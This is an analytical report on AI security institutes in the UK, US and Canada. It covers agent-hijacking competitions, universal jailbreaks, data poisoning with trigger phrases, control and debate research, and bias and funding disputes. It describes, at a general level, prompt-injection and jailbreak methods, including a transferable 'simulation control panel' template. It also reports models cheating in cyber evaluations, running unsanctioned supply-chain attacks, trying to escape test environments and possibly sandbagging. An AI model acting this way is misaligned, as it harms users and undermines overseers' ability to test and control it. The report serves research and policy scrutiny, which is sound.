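A few government testers can try only a limited number of attacks. In late 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with a prize fund of $40,000. The UK institute and several AI developers sponsored it, and the US centre helped to plan the analysis. The 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools such as email, wrote code, or operated a computer through its screen. Of the attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and every model was hijacked at least once.

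In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to count as successful. A program verified that the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a second judge used written criteria to score how well the agent's final answer concealed the attack. The answer had to score above 7 on a scale of 0 to 10. The second check makes sense for studying hidden attacks, but it lowers the success rate by excluding attacks that the agent fails to conceal. These attacks still harm the user, for example when an agent sends their files to a stranger and then tells them. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16 per cent of the cases checked, but its published success rate is 8.5 per cent.

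The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack and look at the response before submitting the attack for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divided the successes by all attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2 per cent. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8 per cent.

Even a low success rate is worrying when attempts can be repeated. The table applies the formula above to five of the models, assuming for simplicity that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

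| Model | Success per attempt | Attempts for an even chance of one success | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 139 | 598 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 69 | 299 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 53 | 229 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 15 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 8 | 34 |

The participants' results are roughly consistent with this. Successes against each model rose nearly in a straight line with the number of attempts, so attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. However, the success rates mostly measure how hard it is to find a working attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, so a criminal who has found one working message can send it to thousands of people.

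In other respects the competition was easier for attackers than real life. Participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote an attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. An outsider writing to Ana would have to guess what her assistant can do and which messages she has received. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper limits for attacks on a single turn of conversation. The competition did not test attacks over several turns, which could succeed more often.

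The 17-fold difference between the best and worst models matters to anyone choosing one. General ability was a poor guide to how well a model resisted attacks. Scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with the success rate of attacks (*r* = −0.31), and the correlation was not statistically significant. Models from the same developer tended to do similarly well. The ranking left little room for favouritism, which might otherwise be suspected because the co-authors included employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta but nobody from Google. The organisers hid the models' names from participants and used the same checks for all of them.

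A developer's nationality is also a poor guide to how secure its model is. The US centre's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* cites the centre's earlier finding that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones. But in the competition, participants broke both DeepSeek V3.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario where they tried each one.

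Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded with small changes in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had succeeded only against less resistant models rarely worked on more resistant ones. This suggests that developers share a weakness in how they train models to follow instructions, and that testing the most resistant model can reveal attacks that also threaten all the others.

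All these models are about a year old or more, and most ran without the step-by-step reasoning that users normally switch on. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition with newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists five more rounds between the first quarter of 2026 and August.

### What the American programme has produced

On 8 January 2026, the US centre published a request for information asking companies and researchers about threats that arise when a model is part of an agent. It listed three kinds: hostile data during training or use, backdoors deliberately placed in a model, and harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has tampered with. The centre said it did not want comments on people using agents to carry out cyberattacks, which separates this programme from the British hacking tests.

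The centre asked which defences work at the level of the model, the surrounding software and the human supervisor, and how mature each one is. It also asked how a buyer could assess a particular agent, what information model developers should give the firms that build agents, whether users could undo an agent's unwanted actions, and how far security worries were holding back adoption.

Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, reported wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the most common position, shared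 by Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one. Companies that already follow those frameworks would naturally prefer this. The agreement that security holds back adoption is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people who answer a government request about agent security tend to think it matters.

While the request was still open, the centre launched a broader programme. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, of 17 February 2026, sets out three lines of work:

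- helping industry develop standards for agents, and keeping American leadership in international standards bodies;
- supporting open-source protocols, the shared rules by which agents connect to each other and to other services;
- research on the security and identity of agents.

The first two are at least as much about getting agents to work together as about protecting them. These two aims can conflict, because every new service an agent can reach is another place where an attacker might leave instructions.

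Identity research concerns how a service can identify an agent and whoever it acts for. If Ana's assistant signs in to her bank as Ana, the bank can't apply different limits to it. If the assistant had its own identity, the bank could let it read statements but not make payments. A separate identity wouldn't prevent a hijacking, because a hijacked agent still has a valid identity, but it could limit the damage.

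By December 2026, NIST had published much on these subjects, nearly all of it preparatory. Besides the summary of responses, this work includes two posts on agent identity, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of a system's life at which they happen. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agents and is accepting comments until 18 December. The taxonomy is meant to inform later standards and practice guides, so a firm like Ana's can use its terms to question a supplier, but it doesn't set requirements for judging whether the supplier's security is adequate.

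The most concrete advice is in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. That definition excludes hijacking, but some of the practices, such as monitoring agents and being able to shut them down, would help with both problems.

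### How the UK institute judges safeguards

The UK institute has concentrated more on customers who want to misuse a model. Its testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many different kinds of harmful requests. They measure how long an expert takes to find one that reliably extracts forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Accuracy matters because some jailbreaks get a model to comply but make its answers worse.

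AISI's trends report of December 2025 says its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, though the effort required varied. For one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method for getting answers about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, it took more than seven hours and a new method. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement and refers to "huge strides".

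That description is too generous, because the 40-fold figure compares two models on a single subject, biology, which is among the best defended. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK institute gave an example in which testers needed about five hours to jailbreak a model on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Developers often add filters for one subject only. AISI also suggests that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to defend, because a strict filter blocks fewer honest customers. By that reasoning, hacking should be among the hardest subjects to defend, since security staff ask many of the same questions as criminals.

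The institute found that a model's resistance to jailbreaks depends mainly on how much its developer has invested in defences, and hardly at all on how capable the model is. Later results from the research organisation FAR.AI, published in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), are consistent with this. FAR.AI tested four leading models' safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break. Criminals can choose which model to use, so the strong safeguards on two models protect a hospital only to the extent that the less protected models are worse at hacking.

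Expert time is a sensible measure because it shows how hard a model is to break, whereas a record of whether the testers succeeded would be the same for every model. Expert time is less useful for estimating danger. If an expert charged $200 an hour, seven hours would cost $1,400, which an organised gang could easily afford, but a beginner might never succeed. Outside a test, an attacker also risks losing the account halfway through, and the developer may block the method once it appears. But if someone publishes a working jailbreak, the next person may need only minutes.

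### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also prepare a hijacking long before anyone uses the model, by poisoning its training data. Developers collect much of their training text from the internet, where anyone can publish. UK AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* groups data poisoning with prompt injection, since in both cases an outsider gains control of an otherwise harmless system through data it takes in.

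In October 2025, the UK institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment in which they trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents that linked a trigger phrase to meaningless output. About 250 documents, which a person could write as web pages in a few weeks, were enough to poison models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain share of the training data, which would make the largest models very difficult to poison.

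The experiment undermined the idea that a model's size protects it. But the researchers chose a harmless effect, and even their largest model was small compared with frontier models. The experiment did not show whether so few documents could teach a much larger model to do something subtler, such as adding a security flaw to code, or whether the effect would survive the later stages of training. An attacker must also get the documents into the training data, which developers filter.

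### Reporting a way round the safeguards

When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they usually tell the maker privately and allow time for a fix before publishing. In September 2025, the UK institute and the National Cyber Security Centre discussed how far this practice could apply to AI safeguards. Some developers already pay outsiders for reports of new jailbreaks, and the institute lists these bounty programmes among the ways to identify and defend against common attacks.

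Safeguards don't fit the custom perfectly. A software flaw usually has a definite place in the code, and the maker can check that the repair works, but a jailbreak exploits something the model has learned. Larkfield's filter might block the reported wording but miss a paraphrase, or it might be so broad that it turns away honest customers. If Larkfield had published Lark's weights, it also could not repair copies people had already downloaded.

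An attack on one developer's model can also work on others. A jailbreak reported to Larkfield may work on five competitors' models, and publishing it would put all of them at risk. The competition's organisers therefore gave each participating developer only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the British and American institutes the full collection. They gave the public the testing software and 95 attacks on one open-weight model, none of which worked on any closed-weight model in the tests. A government institute is well placed to hold the full collection because developers would hesitate to show their weaknesses to competitors.

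Bounties are now moving from models to finished products. Reflection and other developers are paying for a three-week public contest in which entrants try to hijack agents in the software that customers use. Reflection says the purpose is to improve future models and safeguards, though a sponsor could also advertise a good result.

### Are testers finding holes faster than developers close them?

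A sceptic could accept all these findings and still doubt that the work makes anyone safer, because another test mostly confirms what everyone already knows. The UK institute has broken every system it has tested, and the competitors broke all 13 models without slowing down. The US centre acknowledges that the number of possible attacks in ordinary language is enormous. If a developer blocks a thousand of them, an attacker can write another. The UK institute has also warned that the gap between what AI can do and the measures to contain it is growing fast.

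The government replies that early testing gives developers time to act. In Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute works directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before systems are widely used. AISI says, more modestly, that strong safeguards on the best models can give defenders time, as early access does. It accepts that safeguards won't prevent all misuse, partly because the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling.

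There is some evidence that developers are fixing these weaknesses. When Dziemian and colleagues ran their collection of successful attacks against Gemini 3 Pro, 16 per cent worked, compared with 45 per cent against its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants had not been able to write attacks for the newer model, and the US centre's first study showed that results from old attacks can be misleading. A fairer test would give skilled attackers the same time and money against each new version, with the results published. The repeated competitions could provide such a test if the organisers keep some of the conditions fixed.

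The objection is strongest against the hope that developers can solve the problem through training. Dziemian and colleagues largely share that doubt and recommend defences in the software around the model, which restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text away from the part that makes decisions. Ana's firm could let one copy of Lark read her emails with no power to act and return only a sender, a date and an urgency rating. A second copy, which never sees the emails, would write the summary. An attacker could still get a hostile message rated as urgent or another message rated as trivial, but could not make the assistant send files to a stranger.

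An assistant built this way would be less convenient. It could not book a meeting that a client had asked for until Ana approved it, and if it asked her 50 times a day, she would soon approve everything without looking. Ana's firm has to make this trade-off, but it probably employs nobody who can judge it. An institute would help the firm more by providing a tested design or a clear standard than by finding another jailbreak.

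## The case for a broader safety agenda, and how the two compare in practice

Measuring hacking ability, guarding weights and protecting agents from hostile emails all address threats from people who want to do harm. Two groups of critics think an institute that concentrates on these threats will miss much of what can go wrong. Alignment researchers worry that a model could act against its operators even if nobody has stolen, hijacked or jailbroken it. Groups focused on rights and society worry about harm that needs neither an attacker nor an especially capable model, such as software that wrongly turns down people's benefit claims. The two groups would spend an institute's money very differently, so the case for a broader agenda consists of two separate arguments.

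### A well-guarded model that acts against its operators

Suppose Larkfield's security is so good that nobody can copy Lark's weights and no customer can get past the filter. Larkfield then gives Lark a legitimate login to its own servers and uses it to write code there. If training has left Lark with aims that differ from Larkfield's, defences against outsiders won't help, because Lark already has access to the servers. The AI Security Institute's research on this problem concentrates on models used within AI companies, where they may have access to sensitive code and infrastructure.

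UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides the problem into control, which means finding ways to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries, and alignment, which means finding ways to build systems that don't try to.

Control is close to ordinary security. Researchers treat the model like an employee they don't trust, limit what it can reach and use another model to monitor it. A red team then plays the untrustworthy model. To argue that an agent won't leak secrets, a developer would have to show that the red team brought out the agent's full ability to copy data, that the protections work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that it made cautious assumptions when applying the test results to real use. The institute's test environment was due to cover four kinds of sabotage: copying weights, copying other secrets, running unauthorised copies of a model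 inside the company, and undermining safety research.

A good security team could do most of this, but UK AISI doesn't expect today's control methods to work on far more capable systems. Its alignment team wrote in May 2025 that "No known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. If the team is right, a government that only builds better barriers will eventually face models that can get through them.

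The team began with honesty, since a dishonest model can hide every other fault. One of its main ideas is debate, in which AI systems argue about a question and training rewards them so that honest, accurate answers win. A developer who relied on debate would have to defend four claims:

1. The systems have learned to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers when they play it well.
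3. The systems behave in much the same way after deployment.
4. Being right most of the time is enough for safety.

The second claim has a known problem. A dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument with a hidden flaw that an honest opponent would take impossibly long to find. The dishonest debater's work grows polynomially with the problem's size *n*, while the honest debater's grows exponentially. If they took *n*<sup>2</sup> and 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, for example, a problem of size 50 would take the dishonest debater 2,500 steps and the honest one about 10<sup>15</sup>.

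The fourth claim is difficult too. Even if the team solves the first problem, the theory will usually guarantee correct answers only with probability 1 − ε, for some small error rate ε. Suppose Lark reviews a million code changes a year with an ε of 0.0001, which allows 100 mistakes, and only 50 of the million changes affect the protection of the weights. If mistakes fall at random, there is about a 1 in 200 chance that any of them hits one of the 50. A model that chose where to fail could get all 50 wrong and stay within the guarantee.

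The alignment team admits that it is far from a safety case built on such guarantees. One reader who commented on its agenda did not expect debate to work at all, though he thought many of the smaller problems were worth solving anyway. The case that a problem exists is therefore much stronger than the case that an institute can fix it. That is a reason to fund research, but a minister with a limited budget could also see it as grounds for preferring work with quicker results.

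The problem has become harder to call speculative. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of the institute's blog posts, includes a September 2026 finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by tampering with software they depend on. In July 2026, the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Agents in one of its tests that month targeted real people and organisations. The behaviour that alignment researchers predicted is now appearing in security tests, though this does not prove that future systems will escape control.

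In practice, the two agendas are also hard to separate because a hacking test is informative only if the model tries. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, would make a dangerous model look safe. The AI Security Institute planned tests for three kinds of bad behaviour that ordinary evaluations could miss. A model might misbehave too rarely to be caught, wait until the date suggests that testing is over, or recognise a test and do badly on purpose. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 uses, for example, testers who run it 1,000 times have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, while ten million uses by customers would produce about 1,000 cases.

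Even an institute concerned only with hacking would therefore need some alignment research, though detecting sandbagging takes far less of it than solving alignment for systems that don't exist yet.

### Bias, work and everyday harms

The second group of critics objected before the UK institute existed. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations complained in a letter to Rishi Sunak that the summit had pushed aside the people AI affected most, including workers. The campaign group Connected by Data organised the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, according to its *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). The signatories thought the summit favoured speculative risks over present ones and gave a few companies too much say in the rules.

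Some of the groups admitted to the summit published a joint statement there. They included the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies the effects of data and AI on society, and the American research institute AI Now. They wrote in the text published by AI Now that "existing AI systems are already having significant harmful impacts on people's rights". They had in mind software that influences workers' pay and autonomy, automated decisions about social benefits, and biometric checks in migration and schools. Amba Kak of AI Now told the leaders and company executives at the summit that they risked entrenching the dominance of a handful of firms (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*).

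The statement's signatories wanted governments to enforce existing laws first. They asked that any new institute study AI where people use it, as well as in the laboratory, and that it be independent of industry, because "companies cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework". They also asked that the need for more research not delay measures that governments already know how to take.

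These groups had some reason to expect the new institute to listen. Sunak had promised that it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, as The Independent later reported.

By May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute had a more technical objection. Its *Safety first?* (2024), based partly on conversations with dozens of people who work on AI evaluations, gives three reasons why testing a model doesn't show that people will be safe. First, developers can train a model on the test questions or choose favourable tests, and existing methods are "particularly poorly suited to assessing the impacts of AI systems on minoritised communities". Second, developers may change the model after the test. Third, and most importantly, safety depends on where and how people use a system, so a test of GPT-4 alone gives very little information about the safety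 of an app built on it.

Imagine that a local council uses Lark to summarise applications for disability benefits. Lark may have passed every hacking and weapons test and still leave out important medical details when an applicant writes poor English. The council could look for this by giving Lark pairs of applications with the same facts, one in fluent English and one not, and comparing the decisions:

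gap = P(approved | fluent English) − P(approved | poor English)

If officials approved 70 per cent of the first kind and 58 per cent of the second, the gap would be 12 percentage points. These figures are invented, but they show that at least some bias is as easy to measure as hacking. Generalising is harder, because a result for this council's use of Lark may not hold for a hospital's. An institute would have to repeat the work for thousands of uses, or help the regulators who oversee them. The Ada Lovelace Institute favours helping the regulators.

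Criticism grew sharper when the UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, who was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from the institute's remit altogether. He welcomed quick action on criminal misuse, but said that people still needed to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) reports that the fact-checking charity Full Fact also called the change disappointing.

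*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* focused on the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and had little to do with bias. Heidy Khlaaf, by then AI Now's chief AI scientist, had led the original taskforce's cybersecurity collaboration at Trail of Bits in 2023. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would help to clear unsafe models for military use. She also argued that frontier models have security flaws and that attackers may be able to extract the sensitive data used to train them. Her complaint is that the security work might not be rigorous or independent enough, and a better security programme could address it.

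Not all the critics wanted more attention to risk. *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (Center for Data Innovation, 2025) argued for an "AI Solutions Institute" that would help people put AI to use. This proposal was closer to the British taskforce's original purpose than to what the rights groups wanted.

### The defence of a narrow remit

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, set out his reasons in a letter to the chair of the Commons science and technology committee (Kyle, 2025). He wrote that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop remedies for discrimination. The institute could then concentrate on the evidence policymakers needed about the most serious risks. The government also maintained, in a statement published by UK Parliament, that the new name matched the priorities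 staff had "always focussed on".

In evidence published by UK Parliament, one speaker gave a committee a legal version of this defence. The speaker said that British law on equality, data protection and human rights applies to a decision whether it was made with AI or with an older statistical method. Regulators already enforce that law, and the institute adds a deeper understanding of the models. On this reasoning, an institute that worked on discrimination might duplicate the regulators' work, while nobody else in government could test an unreleased model for hacking ability.

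Araujo and colleagues argue more generally for specialising, because a limited subject lets an institute hire for a few skills and tackle problems that experiments can help to solve. It also gives institutes in different countries a shared mission. AI will affect hospitals, schools and courts in different ways, and the agencies responsible for them know those settings better than an AI laboratory does.

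An institute's size also limits how many subjects it can cover. If a useful research team needs ten people, the American institute, with about a dozen staff in 2024, could have covered one subject properly. Adding eight more subjects would have left one or two people on each. This is a good defence of the early American agenda but a weaker one of the British exclusion of bias, because the UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and already covers six risk domains. It could staff a small team on discrimination if ministers wanted one.

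The argument from the division of labour is better, but it depends on somebody else doing the work. A programme that funds remedies for bias doesn't necessarily test the newest models, and an equality regulator has no agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic to examine a model before release. The institute has that access. It could run some tests for bias in the same session as its other tests and pass the results to the regulator, without taking responsibility for discrimination in general. Araujo and colleagues suggest another modest remedy, that institutes publish the order in which they plan to take up subjects and explain why.

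Kyle and Birtwistle both appealed to public opinion. Kyle said the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations", while Birtwistle called it "out of step with what the public wants and expects". Neither gave figures in these statements, so this part of the dispute can be set aside.

Kyle's letter only partly supports a strict security agenda. Near the end, he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that Britain must not ignore them. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* had interpreted the new remit as limited to harms with a clear perpetrator. That interpretation fits the treatment of bias, but it doesn't fit Kyle's inclusion of models that act against their operators, because those harms have no human perpetrator.

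### The agendas side by side

Two international documents help show whether the national agendas are unusually narrow. The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 lists research priorities drawn up after a conference of AI scientists from several countries, including China and the United States. It divides the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The other is the International AI Safety Report 2026, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues.

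The table draws on the duties, priorities and projects that each national body has published, including earlier American guidance. For the two international documents, it records where a subject appears in the structure. A subject without its own heading may still come up in the text.

| Research area | UK institute | US centre | Canadian institute | Singapore Consensus (2025) | International AI Safety Report (2026) |
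|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Separate domain | Named priority | Named in both research streams | Under risk assessment | Separate chapter |
| Protection of weights | Part of control research; joint infrastructure programme | Draft guidance | Not named | No separate heading | No separate chapter |
| Safeguards | Separate team | Agent hijacking tests | Grant for automated attacks on models | Under development and control | Chapter on technical safeguards |
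| Chemical and biological risk | Separate domain, details withheld | Named priority | Grant for safety in automated chemistry laboratories | Under risk assessment | Separate chapter |
| Loss of control | Separate domain and control team | Voluntary practices for incidents | Named; grants on controlling agents | Under risk assessment and control | Separate chapter |
| Alignment | Separate team and grants | Not a listed duty | Grants; helps to fund the British programme | Under development | Within other chapters |
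| Human influence | Separate domain | Only influence through foreign systems | Work on disinformation and companion chatbots | No separate heading | Separate chapter |
| Societal resilience | Separate domain | Not a listed duty | Tools for civil society groups | Under control | Separate chapter |
| Bias | Excluded as a focus | Not a listed duty | Named | No separate heading | No separate chapter |

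The UK institute's agenda is broader than its name suggests. It has a team or domain for every area in the table except bias and weights, and it treats weights as part of other work. In 2025, after changing its name, it began work on societal resilience, which covers overreliance on AI, threats to jobs and the effects of many agents interacting. Birtwistle was right about bias, but his fear that the institute would attend "exclusively" to a far narrower set of concerns did not come true.

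The American agenda fits the description much better. NIST's published list of the US centre's duties still concentrates on the risks that Howard Lutnick named in 2025, and it does not include alignment. The centre has extended its work on measurement. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating uplift.

Canada began with nearly the opposite priorities. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that the co-directors of the research programme at CIFAR, which runs the researchers' stream, said it would start with current and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, privacy and discrimination, before turning to the possible longer-term threat to human survival. Although the programme was the broadest of the three national ones, they left out the environmental effects of AI to save money for the other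 topics.

Bias has also become less prominent outside government security policy. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) lists it as a malfunction alongside unreliability and loss of control, as did the 2025 edition of the international report, which Birtwistle cited against the British government. The 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable systems and has no separate chapter on bias. That doesn't mean the problem has shrunk, but scientists who set out to cover the frontier made a similar choice without a minister's instructions to avoid bias.

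### What the UK institute published before and after

An agenda can list a subject that hardly anyone works on, so one rough check is to count the institute's publications. UK AISI lists 97 blog posts from 5 February 2024 to 26 October 2026. Of these, 25 came before Kyle announced the new name on 14 February 2025, and 72 came after.

The count below assigns each post to one subject based on its title and one-line summary. Posts about several risks, general testing methods, software tools, partnerships or the organisation itself count as general. A post about a model acting against its users' or testers' wishes counts as loss of control, even if the model did so by hacking.

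| Main subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse and cyber defence | 1 | 9 |
| Safeguards, data poisoning and open-weight models | 1 | 6 |
| Fraud, child abuse images and other crime | 0 | 3 |
| Chemical, biological and other dual-use science | 1 | 2 |
| Loss of control and alignment | 1 | 18 |
| Human influence | 1 | 4 |
| Societal resilience | 1 | 4 |
| Bias | 0 | 0 |
| General | 19 | 26 |
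| Total | 25 | 72 |

Loss of control and alignment grew the most, from 4 per cent of all posts to 25 per cent. The first four rows, which are mostly about misuse and attacks, together rose from 12 per cent to 28 per cent. Human influence and societal resilience rose slightly, from 8 per cent to 11 per cent. General posts fell from about three-quarters to just over a third, as one would expect when a new organisation moves from introducing its work to reporting results.

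The high count of loss-of-control posts depends partly on how posts are classified. Six of the 18 concern cheating in cyber tests, unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, or agents that investigated or tried to escape their test environment. If all six counted as cyber posts instead, cyber would lead by 15 to 12. Loss-of-control posts would still have risen from one to 12, which supports the conclusion that security did not displace the topic from the blog.

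The posts on human influence are a little surprising, because the government had announced that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. In September 2025 the institute published a study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, and in December it described large experiments on political and other persuasion. A February 2026 post on AI at work examined how much AI raised workers' productivity, whereas the groups at Bletchley had asked about pay, wellbeing and autonomy.

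The count gives neither side much support on bias, because no post had bias as its main subject before or after the change. The blog gives no sign that ministers ended an active programme, which fits the government's claim that the staff's priorities had always been elsewhere. But the founding paper had included biased outputs, and Sunak had promised work on them, so rights groups may have lost a commitment that the institute had barely started to carry out.

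### Where the grants went

Funding is a better measure of priorities than blog posts, and the clearest British figures are for alignment. In July 2025, five months after the institute was renamed, it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for outside researchers, with more than £15 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, total funding had reached £27 million by February 2026, and the project had chosen its first 60 grantees from more than 800 applications. That is an average of £450,000 each if all the money goes to those projects.

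The projects come from several disciplines. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. A group led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is studying how rules, incentives and what an AI system remembers could influence its behaviour. Physicists at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. A conventional cybersecurity programme would probably not fund any of these projects.

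Other grants funded research on societal risks. UK AISI's *Grants* describes 20 systemic safety projects on what could go wrong as AI spreads through finance, health care and energy. Each grant was limited to £200,000, so the total was at most £4 million. In March 2025 the institute also opened a Challenge Fund, with the same limit per project, for subjects that include cyberattacks and misuse.

The £27 million for alignment came from a coalition, so it does not show that the British government spends seven times as much on alignment as on society's resilience. The institute organised the funding but paid only part of it. OpenAI alone provided £5.6 million, about a fifth, and the other funders include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, charities and the Canadian and Australian governments. Companies are therefore helping to fund research into whether their own products can be trusted.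 Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, but the rights groups' worry about companies marking their own homework applies here too.

The fund is not yet a permanent programme. In February 2026 the institute expected to take applications for another round that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", though the institute still planned other academic grants. The first round shows that alignment work expanded after the renaming, but it doesn't guarantee that the expansion will last.

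Canada's sums are much smaller. In June 2025 CIFAR announced ten grants of 100,000 Canadian dollars each, for one year. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, describes the projects, which can be grouped roughly by purpose:

- two on misinformation, one of them a tool for detecting foreign interference in politics;
- two on alignment and on checking the reasons behind a model's answers;
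- one on finding attacks against language models automatically;
- one on privacy and sexual content in image-generating models;
- four on safety in particular uses, such as chemistry laboratories, robots, programming and agents at work.

None of the projects funded in the programme's first round was mainly about how models can help hackers, and none was about protecting model weights. This differs clearly from the British and American priorities. None was mainly about bias either, although CIFAR names algorithmic bias and discrimination first among the problems the programme should address.

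*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the programme had invested $2.4 million in 12 projects by January 2026. The first ten grants account for $1 million of that. The remaining $1.4 million would match two research networks at the maximum of $700,000 each. CIFAR launched two networks in November 2025, one on synthetic evidence in the courts and one on linguistic inequality. The latter is at least close to the rights groups' concerns. But after its first year the programme had committed less than a tenth of its $27 million, too little to tell what Canada will eventually favour.

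### Figures that would settle the question

These counts don't measure how the UK institute divides its effort, because one post may report a year's work while another only announces a partnership. The largest gap in the counts is sensitive work that the institute keeps secret. Chemical and biological risk has been a priority since 2023, yet the table lists only three posts on it in almost three years. Some hacking research is probably secret too. This secrecy makes the security share look smaller than it is, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

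Staff numbers would help more than another count of publications. The institute gives only a total for its technical staff. It could publish the number of full-time posts in each risk domain and solutions team at the start of 2025, 2026 and 2027 without revealing its methods or targets. Readers would also need figures for spending by subject, including computing power, because a small team that runs expensive agents for weeks may cost more than a large team that interviews people. For the grants, the useful figure is how much of each programme's funding came from the British government.

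Such figures would also distinguish a fall in the share of researchers doing this work from a fall in their number, either of which could be called displacement. Suppose 10 of an institute's 30 researchers worked on loss of control and effects on society before a change of policy, and 20 of 100 did so afterwards. Their share fell from a third to a fifth, but their number doubled. That would give a critic who thinks the earlier balance was right grounds to object, but not one who feared that the work would end.

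Kyle's defence was that other parts of his department were handling bias, so the institute's own accounts wouldn't be enough to check it. Parliament would also need figures for the department's spending on discrimination by AI systems before and after February 2025, and a list of the frontier models that any public body had tested for such discrimination.

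## Do the cyber test results show a real danger?

By the end of 2026, the best models could, without human help, take over a company network that professionals had built to resist attack. It is much less clear how they would do against a network monitored by a security team, because the UK institute's published test networks have not included one.

### From school exercises to a hardened network

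The institute's first findings were modest. In many cases, a model gave users broadly the same information as a web search, only faster, according to the trade publication Verdict. In May 2024 the institute published results for five models, several of which solved hacking exercises designed for secondary-school pupils but struggled with university-level ones. Late that year it and the American institute jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

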